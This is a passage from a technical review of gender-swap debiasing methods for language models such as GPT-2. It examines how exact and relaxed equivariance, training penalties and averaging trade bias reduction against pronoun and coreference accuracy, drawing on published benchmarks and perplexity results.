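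The constraint also worsens R-EquiLM's predictions of neutral words. After "The man thanked the woman because he was", a likely next word is "grateful", whereas after "The woman thanked the man because he was", "kind" is more likely. R-EquiLM has to give each of these words the same probability after both texts, so it can't use "he" to determine whether the next word describes the person who gave thanks or the person who received them.

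One remedy is to exempt pronouns only in the output. A program that analyses grammar could still swap pronouns in the input, where it can determine whether "her" corresponds to "him" or "his". The model would then compare "The man said he" with "The woman said she", but it would still copy GPT-2's probabilities for the next pronoun, so the stereotype after "The doctor said that" would remain.

### Husbands, wives and other unlisted nouns

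In R-EquiGPT2, "husband" and "wife" are neutral words. Suppose that after "The man is a loving", GPT-2 gives "husband" a probability of 0.30 and "wife" 0.01, and that after "The woman is a loving", it gives "husband" 0.02 and "wife" 0.26. The averaged model gives "husband" 0.16 and "wife" 0.135 after both texts. But after "He is a loving", the swap has no effect, so the model still strongly prefers "husband".

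Adding husband/wife to the paired words fixes the sentence about the man but breaks the one with "He", where "husband" and "wife" would become equally likely, just as "man" and "woman" do. Exempting all four nouns fixes both sentences. But the method can't exempt every gendered word, because the swap needs at least one pair to act on. Each exempt noun also keeps its stereotypes along with its meaning, so "wife" might remain too likely after "The nurse is a loving".

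The two descriptions also differ in how they treat words the user forgets to list. In the original method, the user lists the paired and exempt words, and the rest are neutral, so a forgotten "husband" would lose its correct link to "man". In the 2023 follow-up, Basu and colleagues instead describe the user listing the paired and neutral words, which leaves the rest exempt. A forgotten "husband" would then keep its link to "man", but a forgotten "aggressive" would also keep its stereotypical bias.

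### A guarantee for words, and probabilities that do not add up

EquiLM's fairness condition holds for whole continuations because it holds for each word in them. This argument fails when a word is exempt. The relaxed swap leaves "he won" unchanged, so the condition would require "he won" to be as likely after "The woman said that" as after "The man said that". R-EquiLM doesn't meet this requirement, and meeting it would be undesirable. Basu and colleagues therefore promise equivariance only for individual paired and neutral words.

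Continuations without exempt words still satisfy the condition. But if one word in fifty is an exempt pronoun, and these pronouns occur independently of each other, about a quarter of fifteen-word continuations contain at least one.

Even the guarantee for single words has a complication, which is that the new probabilities need not sum to one. Suppose that the five pronouns have a combined probability of 0.30 after a text x and 0.20 after its swapped version gx. All other words then have 0.70 and 0.80, which average to 0.75. Adding the pronouns' original 0.30 gives a total of 1.05 after x. After gx, the total is 0.95. If m(x) is the combined probability of the exempt words, the total after x is

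1 + ½ [m(x) − m(gx)].

Neither paper describes rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Software that samples the next word often does this automatically, but rescaling breaks the symmetry. A neutral word with an averaged probability of 0.075 would have a probability of 0.071 after x and 0.079 after gx, a difference of about 10%.

A different way of rescaling can't solve this. If the paired and neutral words are equivariant, their combined probability is the same after both texts. For each total to equal one, the exempt words must also have the same combined probability after both. Copying GPT-2's probabilities instead gives the exempt words 0.30 after one text and 0.20 after the other. So the three properties (exempt words unchanged, all other words equivariant, and a total of one) are compatible only when m(x) = m(gx).

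A small change would avoid the conflict. The method could give the pronouns a combined probability of 0.25 after both texts and divide this among them in GPT-2's original proportions. All probabilities would then sum to one, the other words would be exactly equivariant, and "his" would still be 20 times as likely as "her" after "The man lost".

### Penalties in place of constraints

The other main way to relax a symmetry is to penalise violations during training without forbidding them. Garg, Perot and colleagues developed an influential version for classifiers that detect toxic comments in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018). Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They wanted predictions to be roughly invariant when one identity word replaces another.

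Their strictest method, blindness, replaces every listed identity word with the same special token. The classifier can see that a comment mentions an identity, but not which one, so its predictions for swapped comments are identical. Counterfactual logit pairing keeps the words and adds a penalty. If s(x) is the classifier's raw score for a comment x, before conversion to a probability, and x′ is a copy with other identity words, training minimises

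ordinary loss + λ × average of |s(x) − s(x′)|.

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and as λ grows, the method approaches invariance on the listed words. A third method, augmentation, adds swapped comments with their original labels to the training data.

Garg and colleagues trained the classifiers on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words for the fairness methods and holding out others. They then measured how much the predicted probability changed, on average, when they swapped identity words in short non-toxic comments from another forum:

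| Method | Training words | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

A strong penalty works almost as well as blindness on the listed words. It works slightly better than blindness on unlisted words, but most of the gap there remains.

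Overall accuracy, measured by AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one), stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But among comments with identity words, the methods that closed the gap missed more of the toxic ones. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. The loss was confined to a small group of comments, so it barely affected the overall average, just as the loss on pronouns barely affected perplexity.

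### Deciding where the penalty applies

Many of those losses came from what Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs of texts that should not receive the same prediction. For example, "That's so gay" uses an identity word as an insult, while "That's so straight" doesn't. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 newly missed comments were of this kind, and that none of the 20 newly correct ones were. "The man lost his" and "The woman lost his" are also asymmetric, because the right prediction depends on the word that changed.

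The weight λ can't make this distinction by itself. In a simple model, suppose that training tries to keep two probabilities close to their original values a and b, measured by squared distance, while also penalising λ times the square of their difference. The best compromise leaves a difference of

(a − b) / (1 + 2λ).

With λ = ½, every difference halves. The difference in "his" between "The man lost" and "The woman lost" falls from 0.37 to 0.185, and the difference between "he" and "she" after "The doctor said that" falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The penalty weakens factual and stereotypical gender by the same proportion. A penalty on the absolute difference, like the one in logit pairing, instead shrinks each difference in this model by a fixed amount, so the smallest ones disappear first. This would favour factual gender only where it produces the larger differences.

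Garg and colleagues therefore applied logit pairing only to non-toxic comments, where they reasoned that asymmetric pairs are rarer. But with λ = 1, the average gap on toxic comments also fell, from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words and used it in toxic comments too. A penalty applied to "The nurse said that" could similarly weaken pronoun predictions after "The man lost". R-EquiLM's exemption can't have this side effect, since it copies the pronoun probabilities from an unchanged GPT-2.

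Pronouns also require several words to change together, but the fairness test of Garg and colleagues swaps only one pair of identity words at a time. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the approach to texts with several sensitive words and uses the resulting counterfactuals as training data. This kind of swap could change both "man" and "he" in "The man said he".

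Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, apply penalties to GPT-2, one of them only in certain contexts. This penalty pushes the two words of a gender pair towards equal probability, but only if a stereotyped word, such as an occupation, has already appeared and no word from the gender list has. It applies after "The doctor said that" but not after their example "The little girl is actually a famous", where "actress" should be more likely than "actor". Unlike a list of exempt words, this rule can remove the stereotype from a pronoun in one sentence and keep its factual gender in another.

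The rule is still crude because it only checks for listed gender words. "John is a doctor, and" contains none, so the penalty pushes the probabilities of "he" and "she" towards equality despite the name. In "The woman asked the doctor whether", the word "woman" switches the penalty off, although the next pronoun may refer to the doctor.

Wang and Demberg checked 100 sentences from their debiased model by hand and counted 12 gender-related coreference errors, such as "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign." They found 7 for the original GPT-2. The difference could be chance, but the counts don't suggest that the context rule fully protected agreement. When they instead trained all of GPT-2's parameters with their penalties and then fine-tuned it on WinoBias, it scored 65.5 F1 on the harder sentences, against 64.1 for an ordinary GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning. WinoBias can't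 detect errors like the one about the campaign, because gender never helps find its answers.

The constraint can also be softened without any training. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) runs a model on a prompt and on a copy with the sensitive words masked, then blends the two sets of raw scores with weights 1 − λ and λ. It converts the blended scores to probabilities afterwards, so they always sum to one. If "his" is 20 times as likely as "her" after "The man lost" and equally likely after the masked version, λ = ½ leaves it about 4.5 times as likely. A further step allows only words that are sufficiently probable under both the blended and the masked predictions, which could exclude a correct word that depends on the masked one. Across six models, the full method reduced standard bias measures by 30–55%, with reasoning accuracy unchanged within normal variation. But "The doctor said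 that" contains no "man" or "woman" to mask, so this method also leaves that stereotype in place.

The newest penalties compare whole responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and in their main experiments trained a model only on pairs where it shouldn't. One of their methods penalises differences in next-word probabilities. They note that this also discourages harmless differences, such as "she" in an answer about a woman and "he" in the same answer about a man.

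Their best method avoids this by swapping gendered words in finished responses. Fixed rules turn "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" into "The male patient should schedule a follow-up. He can call tomorrow". A reward model, which scores the quality of responses, then rates both versions under the same prompt. Training penalises a difference in the average scores. Because the rules work on complete text, they can change a noun and its pronouns together, and the model never has to exchange probabilities among "his", "him" and "her".

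In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues included prompts where demographic information mattered, but applied the penalties only to prompts where the answer should not depend on it. Quality held up on the prompts where it mattered, so the leak that Garg and colleagues found is not inevitable. However, ordinary training for helpfulness increased the bias, and every penalty slowed that increase without preventing it.

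## How far pronoun resolution depends on gender cues

How much coreference accuracy a model loses when its gender information is weakened depends on how often it needs that information to resolve a pronoun. Several groups have estimated this by rewriting the text so that gender can't help, then testing models that haven't been debiased. If accuracy barely changes, the model had other evidence, but if it falls to the level of guessing, the model had only gender to rely on.

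### Sentences in which gender cannot help

In *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) collected sentences that mention two people before a pronoun, then changed the names so that both match the pronoun's gender. One sentence was "Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept", in which "she" can only be Rose. Once "Warren" becomes "Wanda", the reader has to know that the person who receives an apology is the one who can accept it.

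The corpus has 7,455 training sentences from Reddit and 1,269 test sentences from Wikipedia and subtitles. Emami and colleagues also swapped the two names in each sentence, which reverses the correct answer, and counted how often each system changed its answer.

| System | No decision | Accuracy when it decides | Answer changes when names trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based sieve | 12% | 52% | 0% |
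| Statistical system | 9% | 50% | 76% |
| Reinforcement-learning system | 9% | 49% | 66% |
| Latent tree model | 12% | 54% | 78% |
| End-to-end neural system | 42% | 60% | 62% |
| The same, also trained on KnowRef | 19% | 65% | 67% |
| BERT, trained on KnowRef | 0% | 61% | 69% |
| BERT, trained with both name orders | 0% | 71% | 89% |
| People, on 100 sentences | – | 92% | – |

The first four systems scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had almost no useful information for resolving the pronouns. The end-to-end system scored higher partly because the score excludes sentences where a system makes no decision. It was right on only 35% of the whole test set.

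The rule-based sieve always picked the same person, regardless of the order of the names. It tends to link "his" to the name with the higher masculine score in Bergsma and Lin's list, even when both people are men.

Emami and colleagues give no scores for the original sentences, so their results don't directly measure a fall in accuracy. The way they chose the test set also raises the human score. Six annotators labelled 2,000 candidate sentences, and the test set keeps the 1,269 on which at least five chose the same person. Some of the other 37% were unintelligible or fitted neither person, but in the rest people couldn't reliably resolve the pronoun without gender cues.

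The training sentences provide a rough check on how reliable gender is as a cue. Emami and colleagues used gender to label which person each pronoun referred to, then removed the gender cues. In a sentence about James and Jessica, for example, "she" was labelled as Jessica. An annotator checked 100 of these labels and judged 86 correct, 11 wrong and 3 impossible to decide. Some of the errors probably arose because a program had guessed the gender of each name.

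### Hiding one cue at a time

Cao and Daumé tested the effect of gender cues more directly, by comparing the same passages with and without them. Each passage comes from Wikipedia and has one pronoun and two names that it could refer to. Unlike in KnowRef, the two people may differ in gender. Cao and Daumé hid four kinds of cue, separately and in combination, and tested crowdworkers and five coreference systems. They plot the accuracies without listing them, so the table gives the direction of each change instead of numbers.

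| Hidden cue | Example of the change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "she" becomes "they", "xey" or "ze" | significant fall |
| Names | "Lyndon B. Johnson" becomes "T. Schneider" | names are a significant cue |
| Gendered nouns | "sister" becomes "sibling" | no significant effect |
| Titles | "Mrs." disappears | no significant effect |

The systems mostly showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy. All five did far worse without gendered pronouns, and the sieve also did much worse without names. The weak results for nouns and titles don't show that these cues are useless when present, because only 49% of the passages contain a gendered noun and 3% contain a title.

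Once the pronoun was neutral, also hiding the other three cues made essentially no difference to people's accuracy. This is expected, since gender agreement requires a gendered pronoun.

Some of the drop in accuracy without gendered pronouns comes from losing stereotypes, which debiasing is meant to remove, so that part shouldn't count as a cost of debiasing. In one condition, Cao and Daumé kept "he" and "she" but hid the names, gendered nouns and titles. A reader can then use the pronoun's gender only through expectations about roles, such as the expectation that "she" is not the president. They conclude that such stereotypes strongly influenced the annotators.

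In a separate test, the same five systems recognised 95–98% of instances of "he" and "she" as referring expressions, 85–97% of instances of "they", and 0–25% of instances of neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze"). Some of their errors on the rewritten passages must therefore come from failing to detect the pronoun.

Rewriting a text also doesn't account for how its author would have adapted to the missing gender cues. Someone who writes "John and Mary visited her mother" expects the names to make "her" clear. With the names H. Martinez and R. Modi, the author would probably have written "Modi's mother". Cao and Daumé therefore treat the measured effect on people as an upper bound.

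### When the loss is small and when it is total

A simple calculation turns the KnowRef scores into an estimate of what is at stake. Suppose that a reader resolves a share c of the sentences from context and guesses between two people in the rest. Accuracy without gender is then

c + ½ (1 − c).

The statistical system scores 50%, so its c is zero. The best BERT model scores 71%, which gives a c of 0.42, and people score 92%, which gives 0.84. If a gender cue would have settled every one of these sentences, removing it lowers the statistical system's score by 50 points, BERT's by 29 and people's by 8.

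The same debiasing method can therefore harm some models much more than others. A model that can work out who accepts an apology doesn't need gender to resolve the pronoun in the sentence about Warren and Rose. The systems of 2018 mostly couldn't do this, so their results probably overstate the loss for a model that understands situations better. But better understanding doesn't help with "Anna told Peter that he had won", because the situation fits either person and any reader would be close to guessing without gender.

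The calculation applies to pronouns that a model reads. When a model writes a pronoun, it can still need gender information to choose the word even if the referent is clear, as with "his" after "The man lost".

### Keeping a pronoun that the text has stated

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, tested whether models reuse the pronoun a text has already given someone. One of their texts introduces an accountant with the words "her stomach was full". The model then has to fill the gap in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". For most models, they took the answer to be whichever of "his", "her", "their" and "xyr" made the text most probable. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

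Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. When the text mentioned only the accountant, the best model was right 95% of the time. Overall, accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower again for "they" and "xe". The researchers then inserted a sentence about someone else, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early". This lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, but two people who did the task were right 99.8% of the time.

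With five inserted sentences, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 37%, while MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads text in both directions, scored 87%. Most errors by models that predict the next word, as Llama does, repeated the other person's pronoun. Some instead matched the pronoun the model favored when given only the last sentence. Even these scores may overstate the models' ability, because the right answer was always the first pronoun in the text.

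Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten newer models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families for the causes of their pronoun choices. They considered three influences: the pronoun the text had stated for the occupation, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun that fits the occupation's stereotype. A combination of the three closely reproduced the models' choices, with a similarity between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect.

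The stated pronoun contributed surprisingly little. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the similarity was still 0.915 without it, but fell to 0.700 without the other two influences, recency and stereotype. These models may therefore often write the right pronoun because it is recent or fits a stereotype. If so, removing the stereotype could reduce their accuracy without damaging any knowledge of agreement.

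Models trained to reason before answering may behave differently. Trinley and colleagues note that such models make different kinds of mistakes, and cite a 2026 paper by Gautam in which training in step-by-step formal reasoning improved how models handled pronouns. Results may also differ between languages. *GRUFF* (2026) adapts the test to German, where the article and noun show grammatical gender too, as in "der Tierarzt" (the vet), so a model can use several cues to determine the gender of the next pronoun.

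### People who use other pronouns

One objection is that losing the reliance on gender shouldn't count against debiasing, because that reliance is harmful. The cues in these experiments mostly sort people into men and women, and fail for many people who use "they" or a neopronoun. Cao and Daumé give the example of a search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person. If it can't resolve that person's pronouns, it may miss relevant pages.

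One study tested five coreference systems on 95 documents it had annotated, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Of the pronouns in these documents, 35% were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. The highest F1 score was 34%. One of the systems that scored 34% reached 60% on a standard benchmark. The documents differ from the benchmark in other ways too, so pronouns may not explain the whole gap.

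Name lists make the problem worse. Cao and Daumé looked up 104 non-binary people in Bergsma and Lin's list, using the first name when the full name was missing. Of the 41 who use "they", the list marked 71% as male or female. A system that stops inferring gender from names may become more accurate for such people.

A system also needs gender information to respect the pronouns someone has chosen. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tests this by stating a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and having models fill in a missing pronoun in a sentence about that person. Models of up to about 7 billion parameters were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. The last figure is slightly below chance, since the models chose among eleven sets of pronouns. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy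 on neopronouns to as much as 64.7%.

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test in July 2025 with an extended set of sentences. Without worked examples, the accuracies were:

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Eight neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3–98.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9–100% |
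| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9–85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2–70.0% |

For the two best models, the gap between common and rare pronouns had nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with gender, since it also failed on "he", and worked examples raised its scores to 77.9% on "he" and 99.7% on "they". Newer models have replaced all five.

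This test is easier than the one with the accountant and the taxpayer, because each text is about one person and lists that person's pronouns. In the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), models instead continued sentences that contained a pronoun. Most were most accurate with "he" and "she", less accurate with "they", and least accurate with neopronouns. GPT-4o and Claude 4 used the right pronoun more often than weaker models, but accuracy was still lower for neopronouns, which nearly all models tended to replace with "he" or "she".

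To respect a stated pronoun, a model only has to remember which pronoun belongs to whom. It doesn't have to guess from names or decide whether someone is a man or a woman, and Hossain and colleagues point out that pronouns don't reveal a person's gender identity. But names and pronouns can conflict. Tang and colleagues gave models short texts that paired a name with a pronoun and asked them to infer the person's likely gender from the pronoun. When a typically female name came with "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2% of the time, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so only 41.7% of the time. In such cases, weakening the influence of names would help the model use the stated pronoun.

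Cao and Daumé take a similar position. They want developers to know which gender cues are risky, rather than exclude them all. They consider cues such as names, gendered nouns and titles risky, and cues such as syntax safer. In their 95 documents, they found only about three references that both annotators considered ambiguous, so readers can usually resolve references without matching people to one of two genders.

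A word swap alone doesn't separate the two kinds of information. If the swap list contains only man/woman and he/she, the declaration "she/her/hers" becomes "he/her/hers", which makes a stated pronoun wrong. The swap doesn't change "xe/xem/xyr", so the debiased model is no better at using "xe" than the original.

### Why hiding a cue differs from changing the model

The masking experiments remove gender cues from the text, whereas debiasing changes how the model processes cues that are still there. The loss in coreference accuracy from debiasing can therefore be smaller or larger than the loss from masking.

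Debiasing can reduce coreference accuracy less than hiding every gender cue would, because an equivariant model with a complete list of pairs can still use gender to resolve "The king told the queen that she had won". Without any gender cues, the sentence would not show which monarch had won.

Models can also adapt if the debiasing method involves training. Emami and colleagues raised BERT's KnowRef score from 61% to 71% by training it on every sentence with the names in both orders, which encouraged it to use context. A system that loses its gender cues only at test time can't adapt this way, and neither can EquiLM or R-EquiLM, which involve no retraining.

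The loss can be larger because a change inside the model may affect more than the intended cue. Trinley and colleagues found that the internal signals for stated and stereotypical pronouns overlap, and suggest that both affect the answer through the same attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in a text. Switching off 11 of these heads in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lowered its accuracy on 50 test sentences from 80% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads had no effect. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell only from 100% to 96%, so models differ in how much they depend on a few heads. Trinley and colleagues did not test a debiasing method, but in a model like OLMo 2, an intervention that stops "technician" from producing "he" could also stop the model from using "they" for a technician whom the text has already called "they".

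## Tests on text generated by GPT-2

Basu and colleagues compared EquiGPT2 and R-EquiGPT2 with the original GPT-2, measuring how favourably each model writes about different groups and how well it predicts ordinary text. Both new models showed less bias than GPT-2, but EquiGPT2, the exact version, predicted text slightly worse when the swap concerned gender. In their 2023 follow-up, they again compared how exact and relaxed models portray different groups. Neither paper includes a coreference test.

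### Scoring how a text portrays a group

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) designed the bias test in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. It uses ten sentence beginnings, five about respect, such as "The man was known for", and five about occupation, such as "The man worked as". A language model completes each one for different groups, and a classifier labels how each text portrays the person.

Sheng and colleagues call this portrayal regard and distinguish it from sentiment, the overall tone of a text. The sentence "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for XYZ. The difference matters most for occupations. Two standard sentiment programs gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone working as a pimp.

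To build the classifier, the researchers had people label 360 generated sentences, replacing the group's name with "XYZ" so that it couldn't influence the labels. They kept 302 sentences, fine-tuned BERT on 212 of them, and tested it on 30. The classifier matched the human labels on about 80% of the test sentences, but with so few of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

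Sheng and colleagues applied the classifier to text generated by GPT-2. The text was more negative about men than women in the respect task, and the reverse in the occupation task. In both tasks, it was more negative about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people.

Basu and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 without fine-tuning. For each beginning and group, they generated 100 continuations of up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gave 500 texts per group in each task. EquiGPT2 and R-EquiGPT2 narrowed the gaps in regard between groups for gender, race and sexual orientation. The results appear as bar charts, and small differences between the bars mean little. If the true rate of negative texts were 30% for two groups, independent samples of 500 could easily differ by five percentage points.

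### Why equal regard says little about pronouns

EquiGPT2's design almost guarantees its good result. Basu and colleagues reused the same random seeds for each group, so an exactly equivariant model produces the same text for both groups apart from the swapped words. Any remaining gap in regard must come from the classifier. The classifier gave the two texts different labels in three of the five pairs they print for EquiGPT2. For example, it rated a man "well-known for his love of playing the same-sex couple" as neutral when he was described as straight and negative when he was described as gay. Replacing "straight" and "gay" with "XYZ" before scoring would have avoided this by making the two texts identical.

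For gender, the same design implies frequent pronoun errors. EquiGPT2 must make "his" as likely after "The woman was known for" as after "The man was known for", because the word is not on its list of paired words. If the seeds produce matching texts here too, a continuation such as "his love of music" appears in both, and the pronoun is wrong in one of them. Basu and colleagues do not report how many of the experiment's 2,000 EquiGPT2 texts about men and women contain mismatched pronouns, a count that would have measured the problem directly.

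The regard classifier is unlikely to detect these errors. Its training sentences had "XYZ" in place of the group's name, and "XYZ was known for her kindness" looks correct whether XYZ is a man or a woman. Basu and colleagues also saw no difference in quality between texts from the three models, but the samples they print are all about "the straight man" and "the gay man", and swapping those descriptions doesn't change which pronoun is right.

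The test is more informative for R-EquiGPT2, whose texts for the two groups can differ. Its exempt pronouns should usually agree with "man" or "woman", but they can also bring back some of the bias. To choose the next word after "The woman was known for her", R-EquiGPT2 averages GPT-2's predictions for that text and for "The man was known for her". Both contain "her", so if GPT-2 predicts "beauty" after "her" and "strength" after "his", R-EquiGPT2 may still describe women and men differently.

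### What the perplexities show

Basu and colleagues measured perplexity on the test sets of WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, two collections of Wikipedia articles:

| Swap | Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 | 23.85 | 28.26 |
| Gender | R-EquiGPT2 | 23.86 | 28.27 |
| Gender | EquiGPT2 | 24.82 | 29.59 |
| Race | R-EquiGPT2 | 23.85 | 28.27 |
| Race | EquiGPT2 | 23.85 | 28.26 |
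| Sexual orientation | R-EquiGPT2 | 23.86 | 28.27 |
| Sexual orientation | EquiGPT2 | 23.86 | 28.27 |

For gender, the exact model's perplexity is 4.1% higher than GPT-2's on WikiText-2 and 4.7% higher on WikiText-103. The perplexity of the relaxed model, R-EquiGPT2, is about 0.04% higher on both. Basu and colleagues describe all the increases as negligible. They attribute the largest to the difficulty of sorting gender words into paired and neutral ones, and recommend R-EquiGPT2 when the sorting is hard.

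That is a reasonable practical recommendation, but the experiment can't show that exempting pronouns kept perplexity low, because the two gender models also have different lists of paired words. EquiGPT2 swaps many common gender words, while R-EquiGPT2 swaps only "man" and "woman". The results for race and sexual orientation, where the exact model also has just one pair and its perplexity hardly changes, suggest that the length of the list matters.

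Basu and colleagues did not test two models that would separate the explanations, an exact model that swaps only man/woman and a relaxed model that exempts pronouns but otherwise uses the long list. If the exact model had almost the same perplexity as GPT-2, the short list would be enough to explain R-EquiGPT2's result. If the relaxed model did, exempting pronouns would be enough to prevent the loss even with a long list.

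The averaging formula also limits how much of the increase can come from pronouns. With two groups, a word's new probability is half its old probability plus a term that can't be negative, so no word can lose more than half its probability. In the earlier example, where one word in 50 is a gendered pronoun, halving the probability of every correct pronoun raised perplexity by 1.4%, about a third of the increase on WikiText-2. To produce the whole increase, at least one word in 17 must have become less likely.

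Much of the harm to GPT-2's predictions therefore probably occurs on other words. In a man's biography, the swap changes "he" to "she" but leaves his name and every "his" unchanged. GPT-2 then has to continue a text in which one person seems to have two genders, which may worsen its predictions of verbs and nouns as well as pronouns.

R-EquiGPT2's low perplexity is weak evidence, but for the opposite reason: its likely errors are rare. The earlier analysis of the relaxed method showed that it makes "man" and "woman" equally likely after "He is a good". Perplexity would rise from 23.85 to 23.86 if roughly one word in 1,700 lost half its probability and nothing else changed. The model can use "man" and "woman" badly even if both words are rare in Wikipedia articles.

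### How a precaution became a finding

The claim that exact equivariance harms coreference resolution became stronger without a new experiment. Basu and colleagues first wrote that swapping pronouns "may affect" a model, but their follow-up described the problem as one "found in" exact models. The original warning appears only in an appendix. The first paper's main text justifies the relaxed model only by the difficulty of sorting a huge vocabulary.

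For these models, the first paper reports only regard scores, perplexities and sample texts, and the follow-up adds more regard scores and samples. Elsewhere in the follow-up's appendix, Basu and colleagues also justify the relaxed models as "more computationally efficient", without mentioning coreference.

The later paper by Baltaji and colleagues returns to the original reason for exempting words, which is that they don't clearly belong with the paired or neutral ones. The prediction about coreference is still plausible, since it follows from how the word lists treat "his" and "her", but these papers don't measure how often the problem occurs.

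### Choosing or weighting the two versions

The 2023 follow-up tries to improve on the plain average, which can spread negative descriptions from one group to the other. Its main method for text, equizero, chooses one version instead of averaging both. In Basu and colleagues' experiments it works as follows:

1. Generate five tokens from the original text and five from its swapped version.
2. Score both texts with the regard classifier.
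3. Keep the text with the better score and undo its swap if necessary.
4. Repeat until the text is long enough.

The result is still exactly equivariant, because starting from the swapped text produces the same two candidates and the classifier chooses the same one. Equizero made the regard scores more positive than EquiGPT2 did, while keeping them similar across groups. But the classifier that chose the texts also evaluated them, so some improvement was inevitable. A different classifier or human readers would have been a stronger test.

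Equizero doesn't solve the pronoun problem. If it selects the woman's version, "The woman lost her keys", undoing the swap gives "The man lost her keys", because "her" has no partner on the list. The published procedure for the relaxed version, R-equizero, has no separate rule for exempt words. If it leaves them unchanged when undoing the swap, it makes the same mistake. Exempting a pronoun works in R-EquiGPT2 because the pronoun's probability comes from the original text, whereas equizero may take the whole continuation from the swapped text.

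A more general method, λ-equitune, gives each version a weight. A small neural network learns the weights from data. The new prediction is

M_G(x) = Σ λ(gx) g⁻¹M(gx) / Σ λ(gx),

where λ(gx) is the weight for version gx. Equal weights give the original average, and putting all the weight on one version gives equizero. The prediction remains equivariant because each weight depends on the version itself and not on which version came first.

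Learned weights could in principle help with unnatural swaps. The network could give little weight to "The woman lost his keys, so" when the original text is "The man lost his keys, so". But it can't make "his" more likely after "The man lost" than after "The woman lost", because the model must combine the same two predictions for "his" in both cases, whatever the weights. Learned weights outperformed the plain average on images, but Basu and colleagues didn't test them on text, so their effect there is unknown.

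### Several groups at once

Baltaji and colleagues compared the full average over gender, race and sexual orientation with their cheaper design. Both cover combinations of the three, because treating men and women alike, and Black and White people alike, doesn't by itself ensure that a model treats Black women fairly. The perplexities were:

| Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.86 | 28.23 |
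| Full average | 24.64 | 29.29 |
| Cheaper design | 24.88 | 29.56 |

Perplexity on WikiText-103 rose by 3.8% with the full average and 4.7% with the design that takes less compute. Both designs reduced the gaps in regard, including those between combined groups. Race and sexual orientation added almost nothing to perplexity in the earlier experiments, so gender probably caused most of the increase here.

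Oddly, the full average over all three characteristics has a lower perplexity than the earlier exact model for gender alone, which scored 29.59. Different word lists or implementations could explain this. Whatever the cause, differences of a few tenths of a point between these papers may not be meaningful.

Baltaji and colleagues didn't test a relaxed version, though they say their design could easily be extended to one. They also warn that the regard classifier's own bias makes it unsuitable for evaluating a system that people will use.

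These experiments all use a very small model by current standards. Recent work on larger models often takes a different approach. *Fairness Mediator* (2025), for example, reduces bias in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat by intervening in some of the model's layers, so its results don't indicate how exact or relaxed averaging would perform at that size.

### Using the average in training

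Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, used a similar average to train a model by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". The teacher was GPT-2, with 12 layers, and the student had six.

Normally the student would also learn the teacher's biases. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the teacher on each training text and on a gender-swapped copy, and combined the two predictions into a new target for the student. They tried several combinations, including the ordinary average and the larger of the two probabilities for each word. In some experiments they also added the swapped texts to the training data.

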